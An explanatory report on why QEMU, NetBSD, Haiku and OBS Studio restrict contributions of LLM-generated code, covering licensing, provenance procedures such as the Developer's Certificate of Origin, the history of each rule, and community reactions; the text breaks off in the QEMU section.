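# Policies of QEMU, NetBSD, Haiku and OBS Studio on code generated by language models

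## What are these four projects, and how does code get into them?

Open-source projects publish their source code under licences that let anyone read, change and redistribute it, and most accept changes from strangers. Large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text and code to produce new text or code on request, have made such changes very easy to write. Projects have therefore had to decide what to do with AI-generated contributions, meaning code, documentation or other material generated wholly or partly by an LLM. Between 2023 and 2025, QEMU, NetBSD, Haiku and OBS Studio decided to refuse at least some of these contributions.

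In May 2026, The Lunduke Journal listed all four projects as banning code written by AI. Bryan Lunduke, a technology journalist since 2006, founded the publication in 2021. In *The Lunduke Journal of Technology*, he says it covers Linux, alternative operating systems and retro computing. The word "ban" fits some of the four projects better than others. In the Haiku forum thread *Shhh... Haiku isn't blind anymore!*, the contributor PulkoMandy insisted that Haiku's policy requires people to rule out copyright violations but does not ban AI outright. On 28 May 2026, a QEMU maintainer proposed relaxing that project's rule.

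Written rules on AI-generated code are still uncommon. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched 1,000 popular repositories (a repository holds a project's files and their history) and found 118 AI policies, of which 22% discouraged the use of AI. According to the analyst firm RedMonk, which catalogues such policies, bans first clustered around operating-system kernels, drivers and security-critical infrastructure, with NetBSD and QEMU among its examples, and later spread to desktop applications. OBS Studio doesn't quite fit that order, because it is a desktop application and had its rule in 2023, the year before NetBSD.

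### The four projects

QEMU is an emulator, a program that imitates computer hardware so that software written for one kind of machine can run on another. A developer can use it on an ordinary PC to start an operating system built for a phone chip or a mainframe. Many virtual-machine systems also use QEMU to imitate disks and network cards while the real processor does the computing, so much commercial cloud hosting depends on it. The French programmer Fabrice Bellard started the project in 2003, and no company owns it. Its maintainers, who review proposed changes and decide which to accept, divide the code by subsystem, and many do this work as employees of firms such as Red Hat. A typical release contains the work of about two hundred authors. QEMU as a whole is licensed under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), although many individual files have other, compatible licenses.

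NetBSD, first released in 1993, is an operating system descended from the version of Unix that the University of California, Berkeley, distributed. It specialises in portability and runs on dozens of hardware platforms, some of them decades out of production. Volunteers write most of it. The NetBSD Foundation, a non-profit corporation, legally owns the project, and a small group called core governs its technical decisions. The project publishes its own code under a two-clause BSD licence. Tom's Hardware's *Linux distros ban 'tainted' AI-generated code* mistakenly lists NetBSD among the Linux distributions. NetBSD has its own kernel (the central part of an operating system, which controls the hardware), and its developers take care to keep code under the Linux kernel's licence out of it.

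Haiku is an operating system for personal computers. Its developers set out in 2001 to recreate BeOS, a commercial system of the 1990s whose maker was then going out of business. They have still not released a finished version, and *Haiku gets NetBSD's NVMM* (OSnews, 2026) reported plans for a sixth beta release in August. A small number of regular developers do most of the work. The non-profit Haiku, Inc. supports them and, according to its *Trademarks* page, owns the name and logos, which are not free for anyone to reuse as the code is. Haiku publishes the vast majority of its code under the MIT licence, with exceptions such as the GNU C library, which it lists as GPL code.

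OBS Studio (Open Broadcaster Software) records and streams video. People who broadcast games, lectures or church services use it to combine cameras, screen captures and sound into one video and send it to a site such as Twitch or YouTube. It began in 2012 as one programmer's project and now has millions of users on Windows, macOS and Linux, by far the most of the four projects. But the team that reviews its code is small and relies on donations and company sponsorship. OBS Studio is licensed under the GPL, version 2 or any later version.

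### Permissive and copyleft licences

The four projects thus fall into two pairs, and the difference between the pairs determines what code each project may accept. Whoever writes code, or their employer, normally holds the copyright in it, and nobody else may copy it without permission. A licence grants that permission and sets conditions on it.

Permissive licences, such as the BSD and MIT licences, attach few conditions to the use of code. A company may build NetBSD or Haiku code into a closed product without releasing the source, as long as it keeps the copyright notice and the warranty disclaimer. The GPL, a copyleft licence, requires anyone who distributes a program derived from GPL code to offer the source of the whole program under the GPL too.

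QEMU and OBS Studio can include BSD or MIT code, because keeping the original notice does not conflict with the GPL. NetBSD and Haiku cannot include GPL code as freely.

Suppose a Haiku developer needs a driver for a network chip whose manufacturer has published no documentation. Linux has a working driver under the GPL. The developer could paste it into Haiku's kernel in an afternoon, but the Linux authors hold the copyright and allow copying only on the GPL's terms. Everyone who then distributed Haiku's kernel would have to offer recipients the whole kernel under the GPL. A company that had built a closed device on Haiku, trusting the MIT notices in the other files, would be infringing copyright without knowing it. Adding an MIT notice to the pasted code would not help, since only the copyright holders can change its terms.

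The developer may read the Linux driver to learn which commands the chip expects and in what order, and then write new code. PulkoMandy writes in *Shhh... Haiku isn't blind anymore!* that Haiku's programmers often look at GPL drivers in Linux for reference but do not copy them directly. Copyright protects the way a program is written, but not the facts about the hardware. It can be hard to tell whether any given twenty lines were copied, but a human author at least knows which files were open while writing them.

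Projects with permissive licences do use GPL code, but they keep it separate. FreeBSD, which is related to NetBSD, requires BSD or substantially similar terms for everything in the fixed part of its standard kernel, and allows code under the GPL and certain other licences only in separate loadable modules. NetBSD sorts the outside software it ships, such as its compiler, into directories by licence. Haiku asks for a licence notice at the top of every source file and keeps a directory of the known licences. These arrangements all depend on knowing each file's licence terms.

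The same transfer is easy between two permissively licensed projects. Haiku recently merged a port of NVMM, the NetBSD Virtual Machine Monitor, which lets QEMU run virtual machines at hardware speed. The work began in 2024 under Google's Summer of Code, a programme that pays newcomers to work on open-source software. OSnews reports that the port does not yet work fully, so the developers have left it off by default. NVMM connects three of the four projects, so a policy change in one can unsettle users of another. After the proposal to relax QEMU's rule, people on NetBSD's mailing list began to discuss replacements for QEMU. One of them, William Brawner, wrote in *Re: QEMU accepting AI code* (2026) that he had moved from Linux to NetBSD because of NetBSD's ban on AI code.

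Copyleft projects also have compatibility problems. Code under version 3 of the GPL cannot go into a program that must stay under version 2, and the Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, holds that the widely used Apache licence also conflicts with GPL version 2. A project therefore cannot assume it may use code just because the code is open source. QEMU's *Code provenance*, the document that governs contributions to the project, says that even an LLM trained only on open-source code has probably learned from code under many different terms, some of them incompatible with QEMU's.

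### The route of a patch

A patch is a proposed change to a project's files. Its provenance is where its code came from, who holds the copyright, and under what licence others may use it. QEMU has the most elaborate procedure of the four projects for recording provenance, so this section uses a QEMU patch as its example.

Say a contributor fixes a bug in the QEMU code that imitates a network card. The contributor records the fix as a commit, which stores the change with a message explaining it. The message must end with a line that begins "Signed-off-by" and gives a name and an email address. The name doesn't have to be a legal one, but it should be one the community knows the person by, and it shouldn't be anonymous or misleading. The contributor then emails the patch to the project's mailing list, where anyone may criticise it, and often sends a second or third version.

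Reviewers who find the patch acceptable reply with a "Reviewed-by" line, and people who have run it successfully reply with "Tested-by". Labelled lines like these at the end of a commit message are called trailers. The subsystem's maintainer then adds the patch to a queue. The maintainer must judge the code, check that suitable sign-offs are present, and add another sign-off to certify that check. A maintainer who changes the patch notes the change in brackets just above their own sign-off. The maintainer sends the queued patches on as a batch, which enters the main repository after automated tests.

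When several people have written a QEMU patch, each signs off in order of authorship, unless their contribution was too trivial for copyright to cover. Somebody who revives an abandoned patch keeps the first author's sign-off, states where the patch came from and adds a new sign-off below. QEMU also declines most files that a program has generated from another source, such as compiled firmware, unless the source comes with them. Predictable mechanical edits, such as those made with a spell checker or a search-and-replace tool, do not count as generation, but contributors should declare them in the commit message.

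The sign-off line is short because it points to a longer statement, the Developer's Certificate of Origin (DCO). Linux developers introduced the DCO in 2004, after the company SCO had sued IBM over Unix code that it believed IBM had put into Linux. It has four clauses. Somebody who signs off a patch certifies one of the first three, and accepts the fourth in every case:

- (a) I wrote the contribution, in whole or in part, and have the right to submit it under the open-source licence that the file names.
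- (b) The contribution builds on earlier work which, as far as I know, has a suitable open-source licence, and that licence gives me the right to submit the work, with any modifications, under the same licence (or under a different one, if I have permission).
- (c) Somebody who certified (a), (b) or (c) gave the contribution directly to me, and I have not modified it.
- (d) I understand that the project and the contribution are public, and that a record of it, including my personal details, will remain available indefinitely and may travel with the code.

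The procedure produces a chain of named people, each responsible for one step, but not proof. A maintainer can see that the line is there, but usually only the author knows whether the statement behind it is true. QEMU later objected to LLMs on the grounds that even authors do not know this when they use one.

QEMU is the only one of the four projects that requires the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) for contributions. In NetBSD, only a closed group of developers can change the repository, so an outsider's patch gets in when one of them adopts it and takes responsibility for it. OBS Studio takes proposals through the hosting site GitHub, where its maintainers review and merge them. Haiku reviews code in Gerrit, a web-based review tool, and PulkoMandy warns newcomers that answering all the questions of Haiku's developers is much harder than getting the code to work.

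Haiku's contributors have much the same duty as QEMU's, but without the set wording. A participant in the forum thread *Native apps* said that anyone who submits code must either own the copyright or name the owner and the licence at the top of the file, and that code should stay out if nobody can trace its owner for certain. The participant gave a practical reason. If a copied passage is discovered years later, somebody has to rewrite it, and must first untangle it from everything other people have built on it in the same file. Checking code when it is submitted takes less work, provided that whoever checks it can find out where it came from.

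### When the rules arrived

Each project put its rule on LLMs into a document that contributors were already supposed to read. For example, the *Slopfree Software Index*, a list of projects that reject AI-generated work, links its NetBSD entry to NetBSD's commit guidelines. The dates of three of these rules are known at least to the year. Tux Machines' *NetBSD's New Policy* (2024) was collecting press reports on NetBSD's rule by 16 May 2024.

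Haiku adopted its rule on LLMs some time between May 2024, when its *Policies* contained no clause on them, and 21 November 2025, when people in *Native apps* were arguing about the "new" rule.

| Project | Licence of the project's own code | Rule adopted | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBS Studio | GPL, version 2 or later | 2023 | Contribution guidelines |
| NetBSD | Two-clause BSD | May 2024 | Commit guidelines |
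| QEMU | GPL, version 2, for the whole | June 2025 | *Code provenance* |
| Haiku | MIT | Between May 2024 and November 2025 | *Policies* |

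## What does OBS Studio forbid, and why?

OBS Studio's rule is the oldest of the four. It is a short section titled "AI/Machine Learning Policy" in the OBS Project's *Contributing* (2017), the guide for people who want to change the program. The file's line-by-line history dates the whole section to 19 February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The section was still unchanged in September 2024.

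Few projects had written anything on the subject so early. The first policies in RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* also date from 2023, but most came much later. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, studied 67 prominent projects and communities with rules on AI and found a median adoption date of November 2025. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, traced 92 files that contain only an AI policy, 84 of them from 2026.

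The OBS developers therefore had the tools of early 2023 in mind. They name two, ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. At that time, Copilot mostly completed lines and functions while a programmer typed. Coding agents that read a whole repository, write a patch and run the tests became common only later, and the policy doesn't mention them.

### Wrong code and borrowed code

The developers worry mainly about mistakes that are hard to see. The OBS Project's *Contributing* says that LLMs are prone to produce "plausible-sounding, but wrong code" based on false assumptions about OBS Studio's internals or the APIs it uses. An API (application programming interface) is a set of functions that one piece of software provides for others to call. Many of these functions work only under conditions that their names do not indicate.

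Suppose a contributor asks a chatbot for a filter that blurs a camera picture. The filter needs a texture, which is an image in the graphics card's memory. Before OBS Studio code can create a texture, it must enter the program's graphics context, a step that keeps other parts of the program from using the graphics system at the same time. Code that skips this step compiles and reads well, but it fails to create the texture, so the filter doesn't work. A maintainer who knows the program's internals can find the fault, but a contributor who doesn't know them can only paste the maintainer's comments back into the chatbot and submit another plausible version.

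According to the guide, generated code needs a human to review it and probably fix it. Someone who doesn't understand programming or OBS Studio's code well enough cannot do this, so their submission will probably be invalid. Maintainers still have to read and answer it, which takes time away from legitimate submissions.

This argument concerns the submitter's understanding more than the tool. It applies fully to a beginner who pastes in a chatbot's answer, but hardly to an experienced OBS developer who has an LLM draft the same filter, checks every call and adds the missing step. The policy still forbids the developer's patch if the LLM wrote most of it. The project could have required understanding directly, as the terminal program Ghostty does. Ghostty's policy, which Hora and Robbes reproduce, allows AI but rejects contributors who cannot explain their changes without its help. Most projects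 take a similar approach: of the 281 policies that Hora and colleagues classified, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code, and 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, understanding or testing the result.

A rule about origin still has an advantage, because an honest contributor can apply it before sending a patch. People are poor judges of how well they understand a program, so a beginner may sincerely believe that the filter is fine, but they know whether ChatGPT wrote it. Applying the rule at that point saves the maintainer the whole review, whereas a lack of understanding only becomes apparent during the review.

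The argument also gets weaker as the tools make fewer mistakes, and they have improved a great deal since February 2023. An agent that can read OBS Studio's source and compile its own work has less need to guess at the internals. But these improvements don't necessarily make review easy. Yang and colleagues found that the problem maintainers described most consistently with code contributions was a bottleneck in review, because LLMs make a change easier to write without making it easier to check.

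The developers' other reason is copyright, which they cover in one sentence. They note that LLMs have reproduced code from their training data, and that the original licence of such code might prohibit its inclusion in OBS Studio. The risk is narrower than it would be for NetBSD or Haiku, because OBS Studio could keep copied BSD or MIT code, and often GPL code, once somebody had restored its notices. The problem would be code whose owner had never licensed it to the public, or had licensed it on terms that conflict with the GPL, such as a ban on commercial use. RedMonk found that most policies give priority to code quality and the burden on reviewers, and the OBS developers likewise put quality first and copyright second.

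The copyright argument covers the case that the quality argument misses. An experienced developer can check every call in a generated filter without knowing that forty lines of it come from someone else's program. But the copyright argument applies equally to a function that Copilot completes in an otherwise handwritten patch, which the policy does not forbid. Neither argument, applied strictly, leads to the rule that the project adopted.

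### Where the line runs

The policy has three rules:

- "Submissions created largely or entirely by AI systems are not allowed."
- The project heavily discourages the use of Copilot and other assistive AI.
- A low-effort or incorrect submission may get its sender banned from the repository, or from the project as a whole, if the project determines that an AI system generated it or helped to create it.

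OBS Studio prohibits patches based on how much of the patch the AI wrote, but it threatens contributors based on how bad the patch is, so the prohibition and the threat cover different cases.

| The patch | Do the AI rules permit it? | Does its author risk a ban from the project? |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote most of it, with some autocompletion, and it is sound | Yes, though the project discourages it | No |
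| A person wrote most of it, with some autocompletion, and it is careless or wrong | Yes, but it will fail review | Yes |
| An AI system wrote most of it, and it is sound | No | No |
| An AI system wrote most of it, and it is careless or wrong | No | Yes |

So a programmer who writes a patch by hand and lets Copilot finish a few loops breaks no rule. The maintainers would prefer that programmers not use such completions, but they can merge the patch. If the patch is careless, though, the programmer faces a penalty that the policy does not attach to equally careless work done without AI. The maintainers must reject a patch generated by an LLM even if it is flawless, but the policy sets no further penalty for sending it.

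What OBS Studio forbids depends on the word "largely", which the developers do not define. An LLM may write a hundred lines, of which the contributor then rewrites sixty. A contributor may work out an algorithm in detail and have an LLM turn it into C. Another may write the code alone and have an LLM write the tests, which turn out longer than the code. The last two patches are largely AI-generated if the measure is lines, but not if it is who solved the problem.

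Vague thresholds are common in AI policies. Hora and Robbes repeatedly found "significant", "substantial" and "meaningful", but in rules about when to disclose the use of AI. The documentation tool Docusaurus, for instance, asks contributors to say so if AI generated a significant portion of their code. A contributor who misjudges OBS Studio's "largely" has submitted a forbidden patch rather than just omitted a disclosure. The video app NewPipe has a more workable threshold. It generally prohibits generative AI for new features and larger code changes, and a maintainer can see from the patch itself whether it adds a feature.

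OBS Studio's policy does not require contributors to declare that they used AI, whereas 48.8% of the policies that Hora and colleagues classified do. A maintainer deciding whether an LLM wrote most of a patch therefore has to rely on the code and on what the contributor is willing to admit.

It is also unclear whether "submission" covers documentation and bug reports, since the stated reasons concern code. The developers had no general objection to machine-generated text. A guideline added to the guide on 20 February 2023, the day after the AI section, asks for English titles and descriptions that are "at least machine-translated". A contributor who writes only Korean may therefore use a program to translate the description of a patch into English, but not to write most of the patch.

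Many other projects have since adopted the penalty. Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI submissions in the policies they read. Closing the offending pull requests (proposed changes on GitHub) made up 48.4% of them, and banning or blocking users 20.8%. Some projects reserve bans or blocks for repeat offenders. Yang and colleagues cite the data-analysis library pandas, which may ban people who repeatedly break its guidelines, and CPython, the standard version of the Python language, which may block people who keep sending unproductive AI-generated work. The curl project, which makes a download tool, bans people after a single made-up security report. OBS Studio's policy sets no number of offences, so the maintainers may penalise a single bad patch or let it pass.

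OBS Studio prohibits some uses of AI and heavily discourages the rest. Yang and colleagues separate projects that reject all AI-generated input, such as QEMU and NetBSD, from projects that allow AI under conditions and exclude only certain things, such as fully generated pull requests. They found exclusions in 43% of the projects in the more permissive group. OBS Studio's prohibition is selective in the same way, although its heavy discouragement of other uses makes it less welcoming than most projects in that group. Lists of bans tend to omit this distinction. Open Source Says No, a catalogue last updated on 2 December 2026, gives the same "Banned" label to the downloader yt-dlp, which forbids AI tools for any kind of contribution, and the PDF tool pdfcpu, which refuses only work that AI tools "substantially" created. The Lunduke Journal similarly listed OBS Studio beside QEMU.

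### Plugins on the OBS forum

The contribution guide covers OBS Studio's own code. Many of the features that streamers use come from plugins, which other people write and OBS Studio loads when it starts. Plugin authors can list their work in the Resources section of the OBS forum, which has its own guidelines, posted by Fenrir, a forum administrator. Moderators, many of them volunteers, review each resource and approve or reject it at their sole discretion.

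In July 2026, the forum's guidelines set nearly the same limit as the contribution guide. They did not permit resources that AI coding tools had written "entirely, or in large part". Authors could make lesser use of AI, but had to put a disclaimer in the resource's description, whether the AI had produced code, art or something else. A streamer choosing a plugin should therefore learn of AI assistance that the author of a patch to OBS Studio itself does not have to disclose.

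The guidelines are not quite consistent. One paragraph forbids plugins written wholly by an LLM, but in another Fenrir writes that resources made entirely by LLMs, or with their assistance, are "heavily discouraged, and may be denied". Moderators therefore have to decide whether to allow a plugin written wholly by an LLM. Fenrir also discourages authors from having an LLM write the description, because such descriptions are often incorrect, repetitive and too long.

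Fenrir justifies the restriction by saying that mostly AI-written plugins are, more often than not, "buggy, unreliable, and unsafe" and create a large support burden, but gives no figures. Faulty plugins could plausibly create that burden, since a plugin runs inside OBS Studio and can crash it during a broadcast. The streamer may then ask for help on the OBS forum, whoever wrote the plugin. Fenrir's argument about AI does not mention copyright, although a plugin that links with OBS Studio must comply with the GPL. Any code copied into a plugin would at least stay out of OBS Studio's own code.

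By July 2026, moderators had enforced the disclosure rule by removing two resources that a forum member called streamn-dad had posted without the disclaimer. In a forum post, streamn-dad admitted having read the policy beforehand and called the removal completely warranted, adding that a warning would have been nice but was not necessary.

streamn-dad complained about how removal affects users. One of the two resources had a very small following, but streamn-dad was in touch with other livestreamers and was adding features they wanted. The code remained on GitHub, but streamn-dad pointed out that non-technical people do not usually look for OBS plugins there. streamn-dad proposed that the forum tag AI-developed plugins or move them to a separate section with less room in the search results, and perhaps never feature them. This would warn users while still letting authors reach them.

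A tag would be easier to notice than a sentence in a description, and moderators could sort by it. It would do less to reduce the support burden, because a streamer whose broadcast fails will ask for help whether or not the plugin had a label. Authors would also have to apply the tag themselves, and streamn-dad had left out a disclaimer they knew was required.

The member, an engineer who does not normally write C or C++, says that the resources were written with AI and that AI translates their ideas into code. If AI wrote the plugins in large part, the disclaimer would not have prevented their removal, because the forum prohibits such plugins with or without one. To let them back in, the forum would have to drop its prohibition and rely on labels alone.

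## What does NetBSD forbid, and why?

NetBSD's rule on LLMs concerns only where code comes from. It does not address the OBS developers' main worry, which is code that looks plausible but doesn't work.

The rule is one paragraph in NetBSD's commit guidelines, a list of eleven standards for the developers who can change the source tree. It stands under the second standard, "Do not commit tainted code to the repository." The older part of that standard deals with code that the committer did not write. Before committing such code, a developer must make sure that:

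- its licence permits NetBSD to import it and permits free distribution;
- the stated author wrote it alone;
- the author did not copy any other code.

The developer has to ask the author about the last two points. In May 2024 the project added the paragraph on LLMs. Under it, developers must presume that code generated by an LLM "or similar technology" is tainted, and must not commit it "without prior written approval by core", the group that governs NetBSD's technical decisions. The paragraph's examples are GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Meta's Code Llama.

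Suppose a user attaches a fix for a disk driver to a problem report, and a developer who wants to commit it asks where it came from. A user who wrote the fix can answer, but if ChatGPT wrote it, the user doesn't know whose code the model learned from or whether it reproduced any of that code, and the developer has nobody else to ask. A developer who uses Copilot doesn't know these things about their own patch either.

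### What "tainted" means

The word "tainted" comes from the NetBSD Foundation's Membership Agreement, which anyone who wants commit access must sign, as well as joining the Foundation. The agreement (NetBSD Foundation, 2006) defines tainted code as code that the member or the Foundation could not redistribute without breaking the law, a licence or other restriction, or a contract that binds either of them. Badly written code is not tainted under this definition, and neither is code by a stranger who has licensed it properly.

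Members promise not to commit tainted code. A member who breaks that promise, intentionally or through negligence, must indemnify the Foundation against losses from any resulting legal action and may also lose commit access. The promise and the duty to indemnify continue after a member leaves.

The project relies heavily on this contract. When Ruigrok van der Werven announced the LLM rule on Mastodon, a reader objected that nobody could prove a breach. Someone replied from NetBSD's account that members sign contracts that make them responsible, and that the project should be able to trust its members. Another participant pointed out that, with a written rule, a developer caught with code from someone else's repository could at least no longer offer the excuse that they had "just used copilot".

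### A presumption that only core can lift

A NetBSD developer may treat someone else's code as clean after making the usual checks. NetBSD reverses the presumption for LLM output, which counts as a problem until core allows it (Antipov, 2026, *NetBSD сказала ИИ-коду «нет» и собрала $120 тысяч за месяц*).

NetBSD refuses to risk copyright infringement while the origin of the code is in doubt. This does not commit the project to claiming that all LLM output infringes, which would be hard to defend, since a generated loop that clears an array does not copy anyone's work in particular.

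A developer can rebut the presumption only by persuading core before committing the code. The guidelines don't say what evidence core would accept. A table of register addresses generated from a hardware manual might be an easy case, because it contains little that copyright protects. But core could also refuse every request without breaking the rule.

The contract gives the presumption some force. If a member commits Copilot's output without asking and it turns out to be somebody else's code, the member would struggle to deny negligence, because the guidelines required members to presume this. If the output turns out to be clean, the member has not committed tainted code in the contract's sense, but has still ignored a project rule, and the contract obliges members to follow the Foundation's policies.

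NetBSD's guidelines set no minimum amount of generated code, whereas OBS Studio forbids only submissions that AI created "largely or entirely". NetBSD names Copilot as an example, so read literally, the guidelines require core's written approval for even a single line that Copilot completes, though core probably doesn't want a request for each one.

Other standards in the same list cover the quality of all code, however it was produced. Developers should commit only code they are familiar with and have tested, and should get a review for any fix that isn't obvious. These standards would still apply to LLM code that core had approved. Better models therefore weaken OBS Studio's case but not NetBSD's, because even a flawless generated driver has an unknown origin. NetBSD's case could be weakened by evidence that models rarely copy, or by a settled legal view of what happens when they do.

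### Adoption in May 2024

The public record of the rule's adoption is short. On 15 May 2024 the NetBSD developer Joseph Koshy filed problem report misc/58260, a low-priority documentation bug with a patch for the project's website. Koshy (2024), in *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website*, presented the text as an existing "Core Policy", so NetBSD's core group had evidently already decided on it.

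Koshy's patch created a separate web page. Christos Zoulas, a member of core in 2026, added it to the website's files about eighty minutes later (Zoulas, 2024, *PR/58260 CVS commit*). Another developer replied to Koshy in *Re: misc/58260* that they had already put a paragraph into the commit guidelines, which they thought "a more obvious place for the text". The developer also wanted notes for outsiders on NetBSD's contribution page and wherever people submit problem reports.

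The project produced two different versions of the rule on one day. The guidelines cover code "generated by" an LLM, while Koshy's page covers any code "derived from outputs" of one, which would include a function that a developer had rewritten from a chatbot's draft. Koshy also tied the presumption to the Membership Agreement's definition of tainted code, a connection the guidelines leave implicit.

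None of these messages explains why core adopted the policy. Ruigrok van der Werven's announcement comes closest, explaining that "tainted" means the code's copyright is unclear and the code does not fit NetBSD's licensing goals.

### Why origin matters so much to NetBSD

According to its bylaws, the NetBSD Foundation aims to provide a system that people can use "in whatever manner they wish". That includes building closed products, which is safe only if the permissive licence notices in the files are true. NetBSD can accept some code under stricter terms. Its licensing page says that parts of the source tree are under the GPL, and that the project has no time to rewrite everything it needs. But the project cannot handle code of unknown origin this way, because it cannot tell which licence applies.

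The Foundation also encourages contributors to assign their copyright to it, which makes the licence easier to change later. In 2008, after a vote of the members, it changed its recommended licence to the two-clause BSD licence (Crooks, 2008, *The NetBSD Foundation Moves to a Two Clause BSD License*). Contributors can assign only copyright they hold, so an assignment would not cover passages that an LLM had copied from an unknown author.

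NetBSD also has a history with disputed code. Unix System Laboratories, which then owned the original Unix source, fought the University of California in court over the Berkeley code that NetBSD descends from. In *Re: History of the NetBSD Foundation*, the developer Thor Lancelot Simon (2006) wrote that NetBSD made its own agreement with the owners and removed certain files that Berkeley had distributed. The agreement had a confidentiality clause, so for years, according to Simon, the project could not answer false claims that NetBSD was "tainted".

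Simon gave this experience as one reason for making every developer sign the Membership Agreement. Commercial and research users had also asked for a clear chain of ownership, and SCO's lawsuits over Unix code were recent. Simon wanted a "clear paper trail" and thought it sad but legally necessary that developers, not the Foundation, be liable for tainted code they commit.

Simon's account was not neutral, because the message defended the agreement during a quarrel over Charles Hannum, a NetBSD founder whom the project refused to exempt from signing. When another participant objected that the settlement had been between USL and the university, Simon insisted that NetBSD had reached a separate one, but that settlement was confidential, which made the account hard to check. The messages of May 2024 also did not mention Unix. Still, Simon's account shows that the project was treating undocumented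 code as a legal danger eighteen years before the LLM rule, and that core could deal with LLMs by adding one paragraph to an existing system.

### How the press reported the rule

Core's approval lifts a presumption about the code's legal status. The standards on review and testing cover whether the code works. Tom's Hardware, which also mistook NetBSD for a Linux distribution, wrongly explained the approval as human oversight to ensure that new features "actually work".

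Other reports made the rule sound stricter than it is. Seven Spirals wrote in *NetBSD Bans AI-Generated Code*, on the technology site Slashdot, that committers could no longer use any AI-generated code, but then quoted the sentence that lets core approve it. Ruigrok van der Werven's announcement said that such code "cannot be committed" and left out the exception. Hackaday mentioned core's permission and correctly gave licensing as the reason for the rule. It assumed that core would first audit the code's origins in depth, which is plausible, but the guidelines prescribe no procedure.

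The rule is also limited to what developers commit. Antipov notes that they can still use LLMs for research and other supporting work.

Some users have understood the ban more broadly. In June 2026, a user named Chavdar, whose NetBSD virtual machine kept crashing under heavy load, gave the crash traces to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It concluded that NetBSD's driver for virtual disks had not enabled a feature that limits interrupts, so they arrived faster than the driver could handle. The crashes stopped when Chavdar switched to a different kind of virtual disk, but Chavdar did not intend to file a problem report, believing that NetBSD accepted no LLM contributions. Andrius V (2026), in *Re: Panic under load when ran under QEMU*, urged Chavdar to file one anyway because the bug was probably real. Andrius V thought that even the AI's analysis would be acceptable if clearly labeled,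 but warned against submitting code or patches. Chavdar's misreading could have deprived the project of a useful report. A developer had proposed in 2024 to put a note where people submit reports, which might have prevented the misreading.

### Exceptions, and the rule in 2026

There is no known case of core approving LLM-generated code. Core's report to the Foundation's annual meeting on 6 June 2026, published in full in *Annual General Meeting 2026* (Alarie, 2026), mentions neither an approval nor a request. This is weak evidence that there have been none, because the report is only a few paragraphs long, core holds no regular formal meetings, and the guidelines require approval to be written but not public. A developer with permission would not have to record it in the commit message either. In practice, a contributor has no precedent to point to, so calling the rule a ban describes its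 apparent effect fairly well.

At the same meeting, the Foundation's board listed "Anti-Slop" protocols among the major actions since May 2025. They are meant to protect the codebase against "code not written by humans", but the board did not describe them. The board's wording goes further than the guidelines because it presents machine authorship itself as the threat and does not mention licences.

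Some developers had practical reasons to resent LLMs by then. The administrators told the meeting that companies collecting data for LLMs were overloading the project's servers so badly that human visitors had little chance of reaching its websites. They added that LLMs "are all about not expending" thought.

Attitudes to using AI to find bugs are less settled. In April 2026, users discussed whether the Foundation should join Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to a powerful model to secure their software. One worried that the results would distract developers who already had plenty to review. Another answered in *Re: The NetBSD Foundation becoming a member of Anthropic's Project Glasswing?* that strangers were submitting LLM output anyway, and that an official audit would be far better. Such an audit need not conflict with the commit rule if people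 write the fixes. When somebody asked about audits at the June meeting, Martin Husemann of core replied that real bug reports were still arriving at a manageable rate. Robert Elz, also of core, invited proposals for audits that the Foundation might fund, but neither he nor Husemann proposed using an LLM.

The rule was still in force in October 2026, when Antipov reported that NetBSD had received $120,282 in about 120 donations during September, more than twice its annual target. Antipov's headline mentions both this sum and the refusal of AI code, but he concedes in the article that NetBSD drew no link between them. The average donation was about $1,000, so a few wealthy supporters may account for much of the total. The Foundation had also beaten its annual target in 2025.

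Mailing-list posts are better evidence that some users value the rule, though seldom for core's reason. Arya (2026), who started the discussion of replacements for QEMU in *QEMU accepting AI code*, objected to running virtual machines on "unreviewable AI slop". Eugene Andrienko agreed, and blamed AI-assisted development for a faulty release of the file-copying tool rsync. Both were worried about quality, which NetBSD's LLM rule does not address. If core found the copyright risk acceptable and began to grant exceptions, these users would still be disappointed.

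## Why did QEMU ban AI-generated content in 2025?

QEMU's developers, like NetBSD's, worried that nobody knows where generated code comes from. They argued about their rule on a public mailing list for nineteen months, whereas NetBSD's core group published its rule without explaining it.

### From first draft to adoption

QEMU changes its policies as it changes its code, through patches that anyone may criticise. Daniel Berrangé, a QEMU maintainer at Red Hat, sent the first draft of the ban on 23 November 2023. Berrangé (2023) proposed changing the documentation to tell contributors not to use AI code generators for QEMU patches. Interest in these tools had exploded within a year, Berrangé wrote, but lawyers did not broadly agree on how their output was licensed. Vendors might claim that users could license the output as they liked, Berrangé added, but the vendors had an obvious interest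 in that view.

The first dispute was over what counted as AI. Michael Tsirkin, another maintainer, found the term vague and suggested that QEMU accept automatically generated code of any kind only if the scripts that produced it were available under the GPL. Manos Pitsidianakis wanted to drop the words "AI" and "LLM" and require that a code generator be idempotent (running it a second time changes nothing more) and use no statistical modelling. Berrangé replied that a casual reader would struggle to apply such a definition, whereas everybody had seen "AI" and "LLM" in the press. Pitsidianakis's version would have been more exact, but contributors have to understand the policy because it relies on them to apply it to themselves.

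Berrangé sent a second version on 16 May 2024, the day after NetBSD added its rule to its website. He had expanded his examples to the same three tools that NetBSD names, Copilot, ChatGPT and Code Llama, so he may have seen NetBSD's text, though he didn't mention it. Berrangé (2024) argued in *docs* that QEMU could no longer stay silent, because everyone knew these tools existed and would take silence for acceptance. He added that he was not a lawyer and had nothing against AI tools as such, but was "anti-risk".

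Tsirkin thought QEMU didn't need a legal policy because generated code was too bad to pass even a cursory review. He proposed a short question and answer instead, telling people who had prompted ChatGPT for a patch that the result was "likely trash or trivial". Peter Maydell replied that LLMs could sometimes produce code good enough for QEMU, especially if a person supervised and edited it. He said reviewers already knew how to reject bad patches, but QEMU had no process for dealing with the legal uncertainty. Maydell's view prevailed, and the adopted policy contains no argument about quality. QEMU's case for the ban, like NetBSD's, therefore doesn't weaken as models write better code.

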